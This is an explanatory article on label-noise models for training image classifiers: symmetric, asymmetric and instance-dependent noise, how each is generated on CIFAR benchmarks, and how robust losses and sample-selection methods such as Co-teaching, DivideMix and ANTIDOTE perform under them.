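# Types of label noise beyond random flipping: asymmetric, instance-dependent, open-set and adversarial labels

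## What is a label-noise model, and how is it different from noise in the inputs?

Label noise is error in the labels from which a classifier learns. A classifier assigns each input to one class on a fixed list, and it learns to do this from a training set of labeled examples. If a photograph in the training set is sharp and shows a whole dog but is labeled "cat", the only error is in the label.

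That word is a hard label, meaning a single class. A soft label would spread probability over several classes, e.g. 70% cat and 30% dog. The true class, dog, is the example's clean label. Its noisy label is whatever label the training set records, even if that label is correct. Some papers, including *A Survey on Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (Cordeiro and Carneiro, 2020), use "noisy" only for labels that are wrong. The noise rate is the share of training labels that are wrong. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) cites reported rates from 8.0% to 38.5% in real datasets.

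Label noise mostly has ordinary causes. *A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise* (Frénay and Kabán, 2014) lists poor information about the example, mistakes by experts, disagreement between experts, and encoding errors. It cites estimates that encoding errors affect about five percent of the entries in real-world databases. Cheap labelling methods, such as labelling images with the keyword used to search for them, add more errors.

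A noise rate gives the number of errors and leaves out their pattern. The pattern goes into a table, the transition matrix T(x), whose entry in row i and column j is

Tᵢⱼ(x) = P(ỹ = j | y = i, x),

the probability that an example x with clean label y = i ends up with noisy label ỹ = j. Each row belongs to one true class and sums to one, and the diagonal holds the chances of a correct label. The dog row for the photograph above might hold 0.6 under "dog", 0.4 under "cat" and zeros elsewhere. The x in T(x) allows for the possibility that a blurred dog and a sharp dog have different rows. Where all examples of a class share the same row, the x drops out and one matrix T serves the whole dataset. (The order of the indices varies between authors. Santana and Cordeiro (2026), in *Forget or Fine-tune?*, put the recorded class first.)

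### Errors in the label and errors in the input

A label-noise model is a rule for producing the recorded label, given the input and its true class. It leaves the input unchanged. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016) write in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* that "feature vectors are untouched", where a feature vector is the input in numerical form. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015) states the same condition in terms of distributions, saying that the distribution of inputs does not change and only labels flip.

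One can picture a noisy training example as the result of three draws. The first draw yields an input x, and the second yields its true class y from p(y | x). The third yields the recorded label ỹ from row y of T(x). The noise model is the third draw and nothing else. Merging the last two draws gives

p(ỹ = j | x) = Σᵢ Tᵢⱼ(x) p(y = i | x).

Standard training minimises cross-entropy loss on the recorded labels, so it fits the left-hand side of this equation, but the user of a classifier wants p(y | x), which is on the right.

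Input corruption changes x but leaves the label correct, as when a faulty sensor blurs the dog or a form arrives with half its fields blank. Sáez (2022), in *Noise Models in Classification*, calls this attribute noise and treats it as a separate branch. Song and colleagues likewise set aside missing inputs and adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, malicious changes that fool a classifier after training. In input poisoning, someone alters the pixels of training images so that the resulting classifier misbehaves, though every label may still be right. Class imbalance is a shortage of examples of some classes and involves no error, but label noise can also make classes look imbalanced. Frénay and Kabán point out that wrong labels distort the observed class frequencies, which matters in medicine, where those frequencies may be used to estimate how common a disease is.

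The distinction affects training, and researchers usually study its effects on CIFAR-10. This dataset contains 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as dog, cat and truck. Each class has 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images. Researchers treat the labels as correct, so they can inject errors of a known kind and know which labels are wrong. CIFAR-100 is a similar dataset with 100 classes and 500 training images in each.

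In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) compared input noise with label noise. In some runs they replaced inputs with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance, and in others they replaced labels with random ones. They then trained a network for one epoch (one pass through the training set) from 100 different random starts and recorded how often it misclassified each example. With noise inputs, the examples differed in difficulty about as much as chance alone would produce. With random labels they differed more, which the researchers took as a sign that the network still used patterns that the images shared. On CIFAR-10 with noise inputs, the best validation accuracy required a larger network, whereas with random labels they saw no relation between network size and accuracy. Replacing inputs with Gaussian noise is an extreme form of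 corruption, so the results may not apply to milder forms such as blur. They do support the basic point that a network can still learn something from a mislabelled picture of a dog, because the image itself is intact.

Label noise and input noise are not always easy to separate. A blurred photograph is an input problem, but if the blur leads an annotator to choose the wrong label, the training set also contains a label error whose probability depends on the input x. Open-set noise, where an example's true class is not among the available labels, can be seen as either a label error or a data error. Adversarial labels are label noise because the attacker changes only the labels, but the attacker chooses them deliberately rather than at random.

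### Three statistical classes and a muddle of names

Frénay and Verleysen (2015) set out the standard classification in *Classification in the Presence of Label Noise*, and Frénay and Kabán give a short account of it. It borrows from the statistics of missing data and groups label noise by what the probability of a labeling error depends on. Today's names correspond roughly to its categories, as follows.

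| Frénay and Verleysen's class | The chance of an error depends on | Usual name today | Transition matrix | Usual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completely at random | neither class nor input | symmetric | one matrix, equal off-diagonal entries | pick examples at random and flip their labels |
| At random | the true class | asymmetric, class-dependent | one matrix, unequal entries | flip some classes more than others |
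| Not at random | the true class and the input | instance-dependent | one matrix per example | flip labels in ambiguous regions |

The match in the table's middle row is loose because Frénay and Verleysen's classes concern whether an error occurs, while asymmetric noise often concerns which wrong label is recorded. Song and colleagues define asymmetric noise as having the same error rate for every class but unequal chances for the wrong labels, so that a dog is labeled a cat more often than a fish. Read strictly, such noise is "completely at random", because dogs and trucks are equally likely to be mislabeled. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) instead defines asymmetric noise with a separate noise rate for each class. Sáez observes that writers have also applied the three classes to the recorded label itself, and under that reading the table is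 correct. The workable definition of asymmetric noise is the broad one, in which the chance or direction of a flip depends on the true class and not on the individual example.

Sáez reviewed 72 noise models, covering labels, attributes and both together, and found that the same name often stood for different models and the same model went under different names. The simplest model is called "symmetric", "uniform" or "random", but "symmetric" and "uniform" are also used for a second model with a different formula. "Asymmetric" can mean that each class has its own noise rate, that some wrong labels are more likely than others, that each class is mislabeled as one fixed partner class, or that every class is shifted to the next one in some order. In two-class problems it can also mean that only one class is ever mislabeled. "Non-uniform" covers both noise that depends on the input and noise that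 depends on the class. Sáez proposed three-part names that describe how the model selects examples, how it replaces their values and what it affects, such as "symmetric completely-uniform label noise". Papers from 2026 still use plain "symmetric", so readers have to check the formula.

### Symmetric noise, and what "40%" means

Symmetric noise flips each label with the same probability to a class drawn uniformly at random. If τ is the noise rate and c the number of classes, the usual formula is

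Tᵢᵢ = 1 − τ, and Tᵢⱼ = τ/(c − 1) for i ≠ j.

At a noise rate of τ = 0.4 with ten classes, an image of a dog keeps the label "dog" with probability 0.6 and receives each of the nine wrong labels with probability of about 0.044. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) generates its symmetric noise this way.

Other generators select 40% of the examples and draw each new label from all ten classes, including the true one. On average, one draw in ten returns the correct label, so the nominal rate (the generator's setting) is 40%, but the effective rate (the share of labels that end up wrong) is 0.4 × 9/10 = 36%. In general, a nominal rate of τ with c classes gives an effective rate of τ(c − 1)/c. *NLNL* (2019) named the two variants symm-inc (true class included in the draw) and symm-exc (excluded), and both are in use. *Mitigating Label Noise through Data Ambiguation*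 (2023) includes the true class, so its nominal rates of 25%, 50% and 75% on ten classes correspond to effective rates of 22.5%, 45% and 67.5%. *Derivative Manipulation for General Example Weighting* (2019) excludes it and does not compare its results with those obtained by including it, on the ground that the actual rates differ too much when there are few classes.

Whether the random draw can return the true class can make a large difference to measured accuracy. *DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) reports results under both conventions with the same network architecture. On CIFAR-10 at a nominal noise rate of 80%, the method reached 93.2% test accuracy when the draw could return the true class and 79.8% when it could not. The effective noise rates are 72% and 80%, so eight more points of noise lowered accuracy by more than thirteen points. On CIFAR-100, where the effective rates are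 79.2% and 80%, the two scores were 60.2% and 60.0%. At a nominal 20%, the convention made practically no difference on either dataset. In these tests, the convention mattered only when noise was heavy and classes were few, a setting that papers often use to demonstrate a method.

Even the formula in a paper needs checking. Cordeiro and Carneiro define the two variants correctly in words but print η/(C − 1) for both, when the inclusive variant needs η/C. Santana and Cordeiro write that the true label is among the options but then give the formula that excludes it.

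Researchers use symmetric noise as the baseline for comparing other types of label noise, partly because it requires no knowledge of the classes. It is fairly mild even at high rates because the wrong labels are spread over all the other classes. With ten classes, the true class remains the most common label for its images until the exclusive rate reaches 90%. With two classes, if η(x) is the clean probability of the first class and labels flip with probability ρ, the noisy probability is (1 − 2ρ)η(x) + ρ. At ρ = 0.2, an image with a clean probability of 0.9 has a noisy probability of 0.74, which is closer to one half but still above it. Cordeiro and Carneiro think symmetric noise is unlikely to resemble any real labelling process.

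### Memorisation, and best against last accuracy

When the correct label keeps such a lead, a network largely ignores the errors early in training. If training continues, a large network memorises the training set, fitting every label including the wrong ones, and its accuracy on new images drops.

Arpit and colleagues randomised between 20% and 80% of the labels in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and in CIFAR-10. Accuracy on held-out data peaked before training accuracy was high, then fell as the network fitted the random labels. The decision boundaries also grew more intricate over that period, with more and more held-out images so close to a boundary that a tiny change in their pixels altered the prediction. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, slowed the fitting of random labels with little loss of performance on real data.

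Networks tend to learn correct labels before wrong ones, mostly because the correct label is the most common one within each class. Under 40% symmetric noise, with wrong labels drawn only from the other nine classes, CIFAR-10's 5,000 training dogs carry about 3,000 "dog" labels and about 222 of each other label. Training therefore consistently associates the features dogs share with "dog", while the wrong labels are spread over nine classes. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) gives the same explanation: correctly labelled examples dominate the gradient of the loss early in training, when the network often predicts the true class even for examples with wrong labels. Once the network fits the correct examples well, they contribute little more to the gradient, leaving the wrong labels to be learned.

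This account depends on the errors having no pattern of their own. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) compared synthetic errors with human annotators' mistakes on CIFAR-10 images and found that networks memorised the human ones more easily, probably because people mislabel images that are misleading. Learning correct labels first is therefore only a tendency, and it is strongest under symmetric noise.

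Because accuracy rises and then falls during training, a single run gives two quite different scores. Best accuracy is the highest test accuracy at any epoch. Last accuracy is the test accuracy at the end of training, which Li and colleagues average over the final ten epochs. For standard training on CIFAR-10 with nominal 50% symmetric noise, they report 79.4% best and 57.9% last. At 80% noise, the figures are 62.9% and 26.1%. The gap is a rough measure of the damage from memorisation. Best accuracy overstates how well a method would do in practice, because picking the best epoch requires test labels, which someone with only noisy data doesn't have. Last accuracy depends on how long training runs. Comparing one paper's best accuracy with another's last accuracy is not informative.

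### Three families of methods

Loss correction puts T into the training objective. Patrini and colleagues proposed two versions. The backward correction multiplies the vector of losses, one for each possible label, by T⁻¹, so that the corrected loss, averaged over the label noise, equals the loss on clean labels. The forward correction multiplies the network's predicted class probabilities by the transpose of T before comparing them with the recorded label. Suppose that dogs and cats swap labels 40% of the time, and the network gives a photograph of a dog labelled "cat" a 0.9 chance of being a dog and 0.1 of being a cat. The chance of a recorded "cat" is then 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.42, so the correction reduces the loss for this correct prediction from −log 0.1 ≈ 2.30 to −log 0.42 ≈ 0.87. Both versions require T, which Patrini and colleagues estimate by first training a network on the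 noisy labels and then finding, for each class, an example that certainly belongs to it. The network's output for that example approximates the class's row of T. In their experiments the forward version did better than the backward, and the estimate of T was the weak point.

Robust losses change the penalty instead of using T. Cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the predicted probability of the recorded label, grows without limit as p approaches zero, so a few wrong labels can strongly affect training. Mean absolute error, which amounts to 1 − p, never exceeds one. It also meets the symmetry condition: the loss summed over all c possible labels is the same (here c − 1) whatever the network predicts. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) summarises the benefit, which is that under uniform label noise the best classifier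 for the noisy data is also the best for the clean data. However, mean absolute error makes learning slow. *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) notes that its gradient quickly saturates and that networks trained on it tend to underfit. Much later work looks for a compromise between the two losses, such as generalised cross-entropy, (1 − p^q)/q, which equals mean absolute error at q = 1 and approaches cross-entropy as q goes to zero.

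If a network fits correct labels before it memorises wrong ones, the examples on which it has low loss early in training probably have correct labels. Small-loss selection trains on those examples, but a network that picks its own training data reinforces its own mistakes. *Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) therefore trains two networks from different random starts. In each small batch, each network picks the examples on which it has the lowest loss, and the other network trains only on those. The share of the batch that each network keeps falls from 100% to one minus the noise rate over the first ten epochs, before memorisation sets in. At 50% noise, for example, it falls from 128 examples to 64. The method needs the noise rate to be known or estimated from validation data. On MNIST with 50% symmetric noise, Co-teaching averaged 91.3% accuracy over the last ten epochs, against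 66.1% for standard training. At 20% noise, Co-teaching scored 97.3% and forward correction scored 98.8%.

Co-teaching discards high-loss examples entirely. DivideMix (Li et al.) discards only their labels, since an image is still good data if the noise affected only its label. After ten epochs of standard training on CIFAR-10, each network computes the loss of every training example. A mixture of two bell curves, fitted to those losses, gives each example a probability w that its label is correct. Examples with w of at least 0.5 keep their labels, and the rest become unlabelled. Each network then trains on the other's division of the data. For a labelled example, the target is a blend of the recorded label, with weight w, and the network's own prediction, with weight 1 − w. For an unlabelled example, the target is the average of the two networks' predictions. The method sharpens these targets,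 mixes pairs of images and their targets, and repeats the division at every epoch. At nominal 50% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, its best accuracy was 94.6% and its last was 94.4%, so accuracy barely fell after the peak.

Both methods depend on the link between low loss and a correct label, which Cordeiro and Carneiro warn is imperfect. A correctly labelled photograph of an unusual dog can have a high loss for a long time, and a wrong label can have a low loss from the start if it partly fits the photograph.

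## What changes when some classes are mistaken for particular others?

Someone labelling animal photographs is far more likely to label a cat "dog" than "truck", because cats and dogs look alike. Asymmetric noise simulates this with one fixed transition matrix T for the whole dataset, so every cat has the same row of T, which gives the probability of each label. *Joint Asymmetric Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives each true class y its own noise rate η_y, which need not be split equally among the wrong labels.

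### The usual generators

The simplest generator puts the classes in some order and changes a share τ of each class's labels to the next class, with the last class changing to the first. In CIFAR-10's alphabetical order, some airplanes are labeled as automobiles, which is barely plausible, but some dogs are labeled as frogs and some frogs as horses. The errors concentrate on one wrong class, as human errors do, but that class depends on the order of the classes instead of the resemblance that causes human errors.

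A second generator divides the classes into disjoint pairs and swaps labels within each pair at rate τ. Each row of T still has 1 − τ on the diagonal and τ in one other place, but the errors now run both ways. The next-class rule labels some dogs "frog" but no frogs "dog", whereas swapping cats and dogs leaves both animals under each label. The term "pair flipping" can be confusing because many papers, including Han and colleagues' on Co-teaching, use it for the next-class rule.

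Most recent work on CIFAR-10 uses a hand-made set of label flips: truck to automobile, bird to airplane, deer to horse, and cat and dog to each other. Each source class flips to one plausible alternative, and the other five classes keep all their labels. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes in 20 groups of five related ones, such as five kinds of tree. There, each class flips to the next one in its group, and the last flips to the first, as Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) describe in *Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning*.

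### When the true label stops being the most common one

With ten classes and a noise rate of 40%, symmetric noise leaves 60% of a class's examples correctly labeled and gives each of the nine wrong labels to about 4.4%, so the true label is 13.5 times as common as any other. Either pair-type generator also leaves 60% correctly labeled but assigns the other 40% to a single wrong class, so the true label is only 1.5 times as common as the wrong one. Under this noise, 3,000 of CIFAR-10's 5,000 training images of dogs are labeled "dog" and 2,000 are labeled "cat".

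One formula covers both cases. Let τ be the chance that a member of some class gets a wrong label, and let s be the share of those errors that go to the commonest wrong label. The true label stays the most common one as long as

1 − τ > sτ, that is, τ < 1/(1 + s).

Symmetric noise over c classes has s = 1/(c − 1), so the limit is 1 − 1/c, which is 90% for ten classes and 99% for a hundred. Pair flipping has s = 1, so the limit is 50% for any number of classes. If a class's errors split evenly between two similar classes, the limit is 67%.

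Past the limit, the noisy labels favor the wrong class. Suppose cats and dogs swap labels at a rate of 60%. The training set then has the same statistics as one in which they swap at 40% and the words "cat" and "dog" have changed places. No method that uses only the noisy labels can tell the two cases apart. A method needs either some clean labels or the assumption that the true label is the most common one within each class. The robust-loss theorems make that assumption, with the same limits as above.

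### Why equal nominal rates are not equal

The CIFAR-10 recipe mislabels images from only five of the ten classes: trucks, birds, deer, cats and dogs. At a nominal rate of 40%, it changes 2,000 labels in each of the five, so 10,000 of the 50,000 labels are wrong. The effective rate is therefore 20%, and is always half the nominal rate. The CIFAR-100 recipe changes some labels in every class to a neighbouring class, so a nominal 40% is an effective 40%. "40% asymmetric noise" therefore means twice as many wrong labels on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10, even in the same table of results.

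The recipe also unbalances the dataset. At a nominal noise rate of 40%, "automobile" gains 2,000 trucks and grows to 7,000 images, while "truck" shrinks to 3,000. Every "truck" label is then correct, but 29% of "automobile" labels are wrong, even though no automobile was relabeled. The frog and ship classes are unaffected.

Differences in reported accuracy can come from the number of wrong labels alone. A network that memorised the noise and reproduced it on new images would be right 60% of the time at 40% symmetric noise and 80% of the time under the recipe at a nominal 40%, which mislabels only 20% of images overall. In the joint-loss experiments of Wang and colleagues, standard training scored 58.1% and 73.9% in these two settings, which makes asymmetric noise look much milder. The fairer comparison is with 20% symmetric noise, where standard training scored 75.2%, about the same as under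 the recipe. On CIFAR-100, where the effective rates do match, it scored 39.7% at 40% symmetric noise and 41.5% at 40% asymmetric noise.

Confusing the two rates can also lead to bad settings for a method. A small-loss method that takes the nominal 40% as its noise rate discards 40% of the training set, but only 20% of the labels are wrong, so at least half of the discarded labels are correct. The effective rate can mislead too, because it averages over classes, and 40% of the trucks are still mislabeled, ten points short of the limit. At a nominal 50%, only a quarter of all labels would be wrong, yet images in five classes would be as likely to get their partner class's label as their own. The published tables for this recipe generally stop at 40%.

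### Loss functions under both kinds of noise

The table below gives last-epoch test accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, averaged over three runs of an eight-layer convolutional network trained for 120 epochs. The last column uses the recipe at a nominal 40%, so the first column is the fair comparison by number of wrong labels.

| Loss | 20% symmetric | 40% symmetric | 40% asymmetric (20% effective) |
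|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (standard training) | 75.2 | 58.1 | 73.9 |
| Generalised cross-entropy, q = 0.9 | 87.0 | 83.7 | 69.1 |
| Mean absolute error | not given | 82.0 | 57.9 |
| Normalised cross-entropy + scaled mean absolute error | 88.9 | 85.9 | 77.9 |
| Joint Asymmetric Loss | 90.0 | 87.5 | 79.5 |
| Variation-bounded loss (exponential form) | 90.2 | 87.4 | 80.2 |
| ANTIDOTE | 90.3 | 87.7 | 84.6 |

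The rows for generalised cross-entropy and the variation-bounded loss come from Wang and colleagues' variation-bounded paper. The ANTIDOTE rows come from *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (Birrell and Ebrahimi, 2025), and the others come from the joint-loss paper.

At 40% noise, mean absolute error scores 24 points above standard training when the noise is symmetric and 16 points below it when the noise is asymmetric. Generalised cross-entropy shows the same reversal gradually, because raising its parameter q moves it from cross-entropy towards mean absolute error. At 40% asymmetric noise, it scores 74.0% with q = 0.7 in Birrell and Ebrahimi's table and 69.1% with q = 0.9, while mean absolute error, which is the case q = 1, scores 57.9%. These three figures come from different papers, so the sizes of the drops are approximate, but the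 score clearly falls as q rises.

The arithmetic from two subsections back suggests why. Suppose the loss is 1 − p, where p is the predicted probability of the recorded label. When the network moves a little probability from "cat" to "dog", the average loss over dogs falls at a rate equal to the share of dogs labelled "dog" minus the share labelled "cat". That rate is 0.6 − 0.044 = 0.556 under 40% symmetric noise, but only 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 when 40% of dogs are labelled "cat". The best answer is "dog" in both cases, but the gradient towards it is nearly three times smaller in the second, and training with mean absolute error was already slow.

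Joint Asymmetric Loss is an attempt to keep the robustness and restore the pull. The name refers to a property of the loss, and it has nothing to do with asymmetric noise: a loss is "asymmetric" if, for a mixture of labels with one in the lead, its minimum is full confidence in the leading label. The method adds two terms. Normalised cross-entropy divides the cross-entropy for the recorded label by its sum over all possible labels, which caps it. The second term is a squared error,

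(1/c) Σₖ (a·eₖ − pₖ)²,

where eₖ is 1 for the recorded label and 0 for the others, and a is a constant. With a = 30, the setting for CIFAR-10, the push on the recorded label's probability is nearly the same whether the network finds the label plausible or absurd, so suspicious examples get no extra weight.

At 40% asymmetric noise, the squared error alone scores 58.1% and normalised cross-entropy alone scores 65.3%, but together they reach 79.5%. Wang and colleagues attribute the poor separate scores to underfitting. The squared error with a = 30 meets their theoretical condition for tolerating this noise, but it still performs poorly alone because the theorem concerns the best possible classifier, which a real network may never reach. LT-APL did slightly better than the joint loss at 40% asymmetric noise, with 80.0% according to its original paper, but it managed only 40.9% at 80% symmetric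 noise, where the joint loss reached 65.4%. On CIFAR-100 at 40% asymmetric noise, Wang and colleagues report a 10% gain over earlier methods.

Variation-bounded losses reach similar scores by instead capping the ratio between a loss's steepest and gentlest slopes, so that implausible labels cannot dominate training. A loss tolerates the noise if this ratio is no more than the true label's probability divided by that of the most likely wrong label, which is the 13.5 or 1.5 worked out above. To meet this condition under pair-type noise, a loss must be almost a straight line, close to the mean absolute error, which trains badly.

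ANTIDOTE weights each example in a small batch by a factor proportional to exp(−loss/λ), so examples that fit badly count for little. A budget δ limits how far the weights may move from equal, and λ is adjusted automatically to that budget. The version tested here sets δ = log(1/(1 − r)), which allows the method to ignore at most a fraction r of the examples. On CIFAR-10 with 40% asymmetric noise, it scored 84.60%, against 79.43% for the best competitor in its table, normalised cross-entropy plus scaled mean absolute error. With 40% symmetric noise, its lead was only about 1.6 points. On CIFAR-100 with 40% asymmetric noise, it scored 57.89%, against 48.51% for the best competitor in its table. Its lead over the variation-bounded losses is smaller, as the best of them scored 51.2% on the same recipe.

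Some of ANTIDOTE's lead probably comes from tuning. Birrell and Ebrahimi chose the budget δ separately for each noise rate, whereas the joint loss used one setting for all of CIFAR-10. At 20% symmetric noise, accuracy ranged from 85.1% to 90.3% over the budgets they tried, and their main results report the top value. Their chosen budgets also reflect the halved rate under asymmetric noise, allowing the method to ignore up to 43% of examples at 40% symmetric noise but only 30% at a nominal 40% asymmetric noise. A variant that adjusts its own budget, with one setting for 20%, 30% and 40% asymmetric noise, still scored 83.0% at 40%.

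Birrell and Ebrahimi also copied their competitors' scores from an earlier paper instead of rerunning the methods. This does not seem to have favored ANTIDOTE, since the runner-up's copied score of 79.4% is higher than the 77.8% to 78.0% reported for it in both of the other loss papers and in *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning*. The learning rates may differ, though. ANTIDOTE's starts at 0.05 and drops tenfold at epoch 100, while the Wang papers, which follow much the same earlier experiments, start at 0.01 and decrease it smoothly. Even so, a lead of three to five points over several well-tuned losses is hard to explain by the schedule alone.

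Robust losses lose more accuracy than standard training does when the same number of label errors is concentrated, with each class mistaken for one particular other class, instead of spread evenly. Switching from 20% symmetric noise to the asymmetric recipe at an effective 20% lowers accuracy by about one point for standard training, ten for Joint Asymmetric Loss and six for ANTIDOTE. The pattern is the same on CIFAR-100 at an effective 40%. The variation-bounded loss that did best under asymmetric noise scored 64.8% with symmetric errors and 51.2% with asymmetric ones, while standard training did slightly better with asymmetric errors. Except for plain mean absolute error and generalised cross-entropy, the losses in the table still beat standard training under asymmetric noise, but by much less than under symmetric noise.

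### What a fixed matrix leaves out

A fixed T gives every example of a class the same chance of error. In the CIFAR-10 recipe, a deer with its antlers in plain view is as likely to be labelled "horse" as a blurred deer with no antlers, although a person would hesitate only over the blurred one. Because the recipe chooses which deer to mislabel at random, the mislabelled deer are, on average, no harder to recognise than the others, and a network that has learned from the correctly labelled ones has a good chance of detecting the wrong labels.

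The matrix T records only averages over a class, so it cannot show whether some images are mislabelled more often than others. Two datasets could each have 40% of their dogs labelled "cat". In the first, each dog had a 40% chance of the wrong label. In the second, the annotators always mislabelled the most catlike 40% of dogs and never the rest. Both datasets have the same T, but the most catlike dogs in the second had no chance of a correct label. The 50% limit on wrong labels has to hold for each kind of image, and a class average of 40% does not guarantee that.

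## How is noise simulated when the chance of error depends on the example?

Instance-dependent noise replaces the fixed matrix with a separate matrix T(x) for each example, so two images of the same class can differ in how likely they are to be mislabeled and in which wrong labels they are likely to get. It simulates annotators who label a typical photograph correctly but guess when the subject is blurred, half hidden or unusual. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives medical image diagnosis as the standard example.

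For two classes, the same paper writes ρ₊(x) for the chance that a positive example x gets a negative label and ρ₋(x) for the reverse, and assumes that

ρ₊(x) + ρ₋(x) < 1 for every x.

Suppose annotators call a certain blurred dog "cat" 70% of the time and an equally blurred cat "dog" 20% of the time. The two error rates sum to 0.9, and because this is below 1, a dog that blurred still gets the label "dog" more often (30%) than a cat does (20%). The label therefore carries some information about the animal. Not every generator below keeps the sum under 1.

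Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption*, tested whether a fixed matrix could explain the labels of Clothing1M, a set of about a million clothing photographs from shopping websites, in 14 classes. Under class-dependent noise, an image reveals nothing about its recorded label beyond what its true class reveals. Anyone predicting recorded labels can then do no better than name the most common label for each true class, so the error cannot fall below

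1 − Σₚ wₚ maxᵩ Tₚᵩ,

where wₚ is the share of examples in class p. With estimates from the dataset's manually checked images, this floor is 38.2%. A network trained on half the images predicted the recorded labels of the other half with an error of only 16.1%. If the noise were class-dependent, the probability of such a result would be below 10⁻²¹²⁵⁰. That figure treats the estimated matrix as exact, but the estimate would have to be very poor to close a gap of 22 points. The network had evidently learned which images attract which wrong labels.

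### Parts and random projections

Xia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Part-dependent Label Noise*, start from the idea that people recognise objects by their parts. If annotators go wrong by misreading parts, such as a pair of pointed ears, then an image's transition matrix should be a blend of one matrix per part:

T(x) ≈ Σⱼ hⱼ(x) Pʲ.

Here Pʲ is the transition matrix of part j. The weights hⱼ(x) are non-negative, sum to one, and are chosen so that the parts best reconstruct the image's features. A method that has to learn T(x) needs some assumption of this kind, because noisy labels alone do not determine T(x).

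The generator in the same paper uses the whole image rather than its parts. It first draws a flip rate qᵢ for each example from a normal distribution with mean τ and standard deviation 0.1, cut off at 0 and 1. It then draws a matrix of random numbers for each class and multiplies the image's pixel values by the matrix of its true class to get one score per class. It removes the true class's score, turns the others into probabilities with the softmax function (e raised to each score, divided by the total), and scales them to sum to qᵢ. The true label gets the remaining probability, 1 − qᵢ, and the generator draws the recorded label from these probabilities.

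The flip rate qᵢ is drawn at random, independently of the image, so a blurred dog is no more likely to get a wrong label than a sharp one. The image affects only which wrong label is chosen, through random weights on its pixels, so a dog may become a "ship" because of the brightness of a corner. Because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, the scores for the nine wrong classes are usually many units apart, and softmax gives nearly all of qᵢ to one of them. For any single image the noise therefore behaves much like pair flipping, including its limit of 50%. Standard training on CIFAR-10 scored 74.5% at τ = 10% and 38.9% at τ = 50%.

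Xia and colleagues also measured how well a blend of parts reproduces this noise. At 50% noise, a learned class-dependent matrix differed from an image's true row by 0.945 on average, measured as a sum of absolute differences, which cannot exceed 2. A blend of ten parts reduced the error to 0.840, and a further correction step reduced it to about 0.81. The small improvement is unsurprising, since the noise was not generated from parts.

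### Noise that grows towards the decision boundary

The decision boundary between two classes is the set of inputs for which both are equally likely. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Feature-Dependent Label Noise*, define a family of noise that can be arbitrarily heavy near the boundary but must fade away from it. Let η(x) be the clean probability of class 1, and τ₁₀(x) the chance that a true 1 becomes a 0. The noise belongs to the family if there are positive constants c₁ and c₂ and a margin t₀ between 0 and ½ such that

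τ₁₀(x) ≤ c₁[1 − η(x)]^(1 + c₂) wherever η(x) ≥ ½ + t₀,

with a matching condition for true 0s. Within the margin, every label may be wrong.

A generator of such noise needs η(x), which nobody knows for photographs. Zhang and colleagues train a network on the original CIFAR labels and use its predicted probabilities as η(x). They then redraw every clean label from those probabilities, which makes the network the best possible classifier by construction. Errors always run from the network's top class to its runner-up. With g for the gap between the two probabilities, the chance of a flip takes one of three forms:

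- Type I: ½ − ½g²
- Type II: 1 − g³
- Type III: 1 − (g³ + g² + g)/3

For an image with a gap of 0.9, the three formulas give error probabilities of 9.5%, 27.1% and 18.7%. With a gap of 0.1, they give 49.5%, 99.9% and 96.3%. A constant multiplier then brings the overall noise rate to 35% or 70%.

The three functions fit the definition only loosely. With two classes, g = 2η − 1, and all three shrink in proportion to 1 − η as η approaches 1, but the definition requires a faster decrease. On a finite dataset, a large enough c₁ hides the difference.

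The 70% setting sends most labels to a single wrong class, far past the 50% limit for this kind of noise. Under Type I noise on CIFAR-10, standard training scored 78.1% at the 35% rate and 42.0% at the 70% rate, where the best of the six methods tested reached only 42.7%. When Zhang and colleagues instead mixed Type I noise with 60% uniform noise, roughly 70% of the labels were again wrong, but standard training scored 64.3% because the uniform errors spread over many classes and the true label kept more of its lead over any single wrong one.

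### Using a model's mistakes as labels

Chen and colleagues generate noise with only one training run. They train a network on the clean labels and average its predicted probabilities for each image over all epochs. If a photograph of a dog averages 0.55 for "dog" and 0.38 for "cat", its mislabelling score is 0.38 and its candidate wrong label is "cat". The generator then ranks all images by this score and flips the labels of the top p%, so the noise rate is exactly p%. This assumes that annotators would mislabel the images that a network has difficulty classifying for much of its training.

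Once the network has finished training, an image above the cut always gets the wrong label, and one below it never does. This is the case of annotators who mislabel the most catlike 40% of dogs every time, and it breaks the condition that ρ₊(x) + ρ₋(x) stay below 1. It also undermines methods that pick out correctly labelled examples, because even removing every wrong label would leave no ambiguous dogs in the training set. Under class-dependent noise, by contrast, the correctly labelled dogs are a fair sample of all dogs.

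Chen and colleagues compared this instance-dependent noise with uniform noise at equal rates on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Networks fitted the instance-dependent errors more easily, reaching higher accuracy on the noisy training labels. Their test accuracy peaked much lower but fell less from that peak by the end of training. On MNIST, test accuracy began to fall very early. Networks still learned correct labels first and memorised wrong ones later, but this pattern was weaker.

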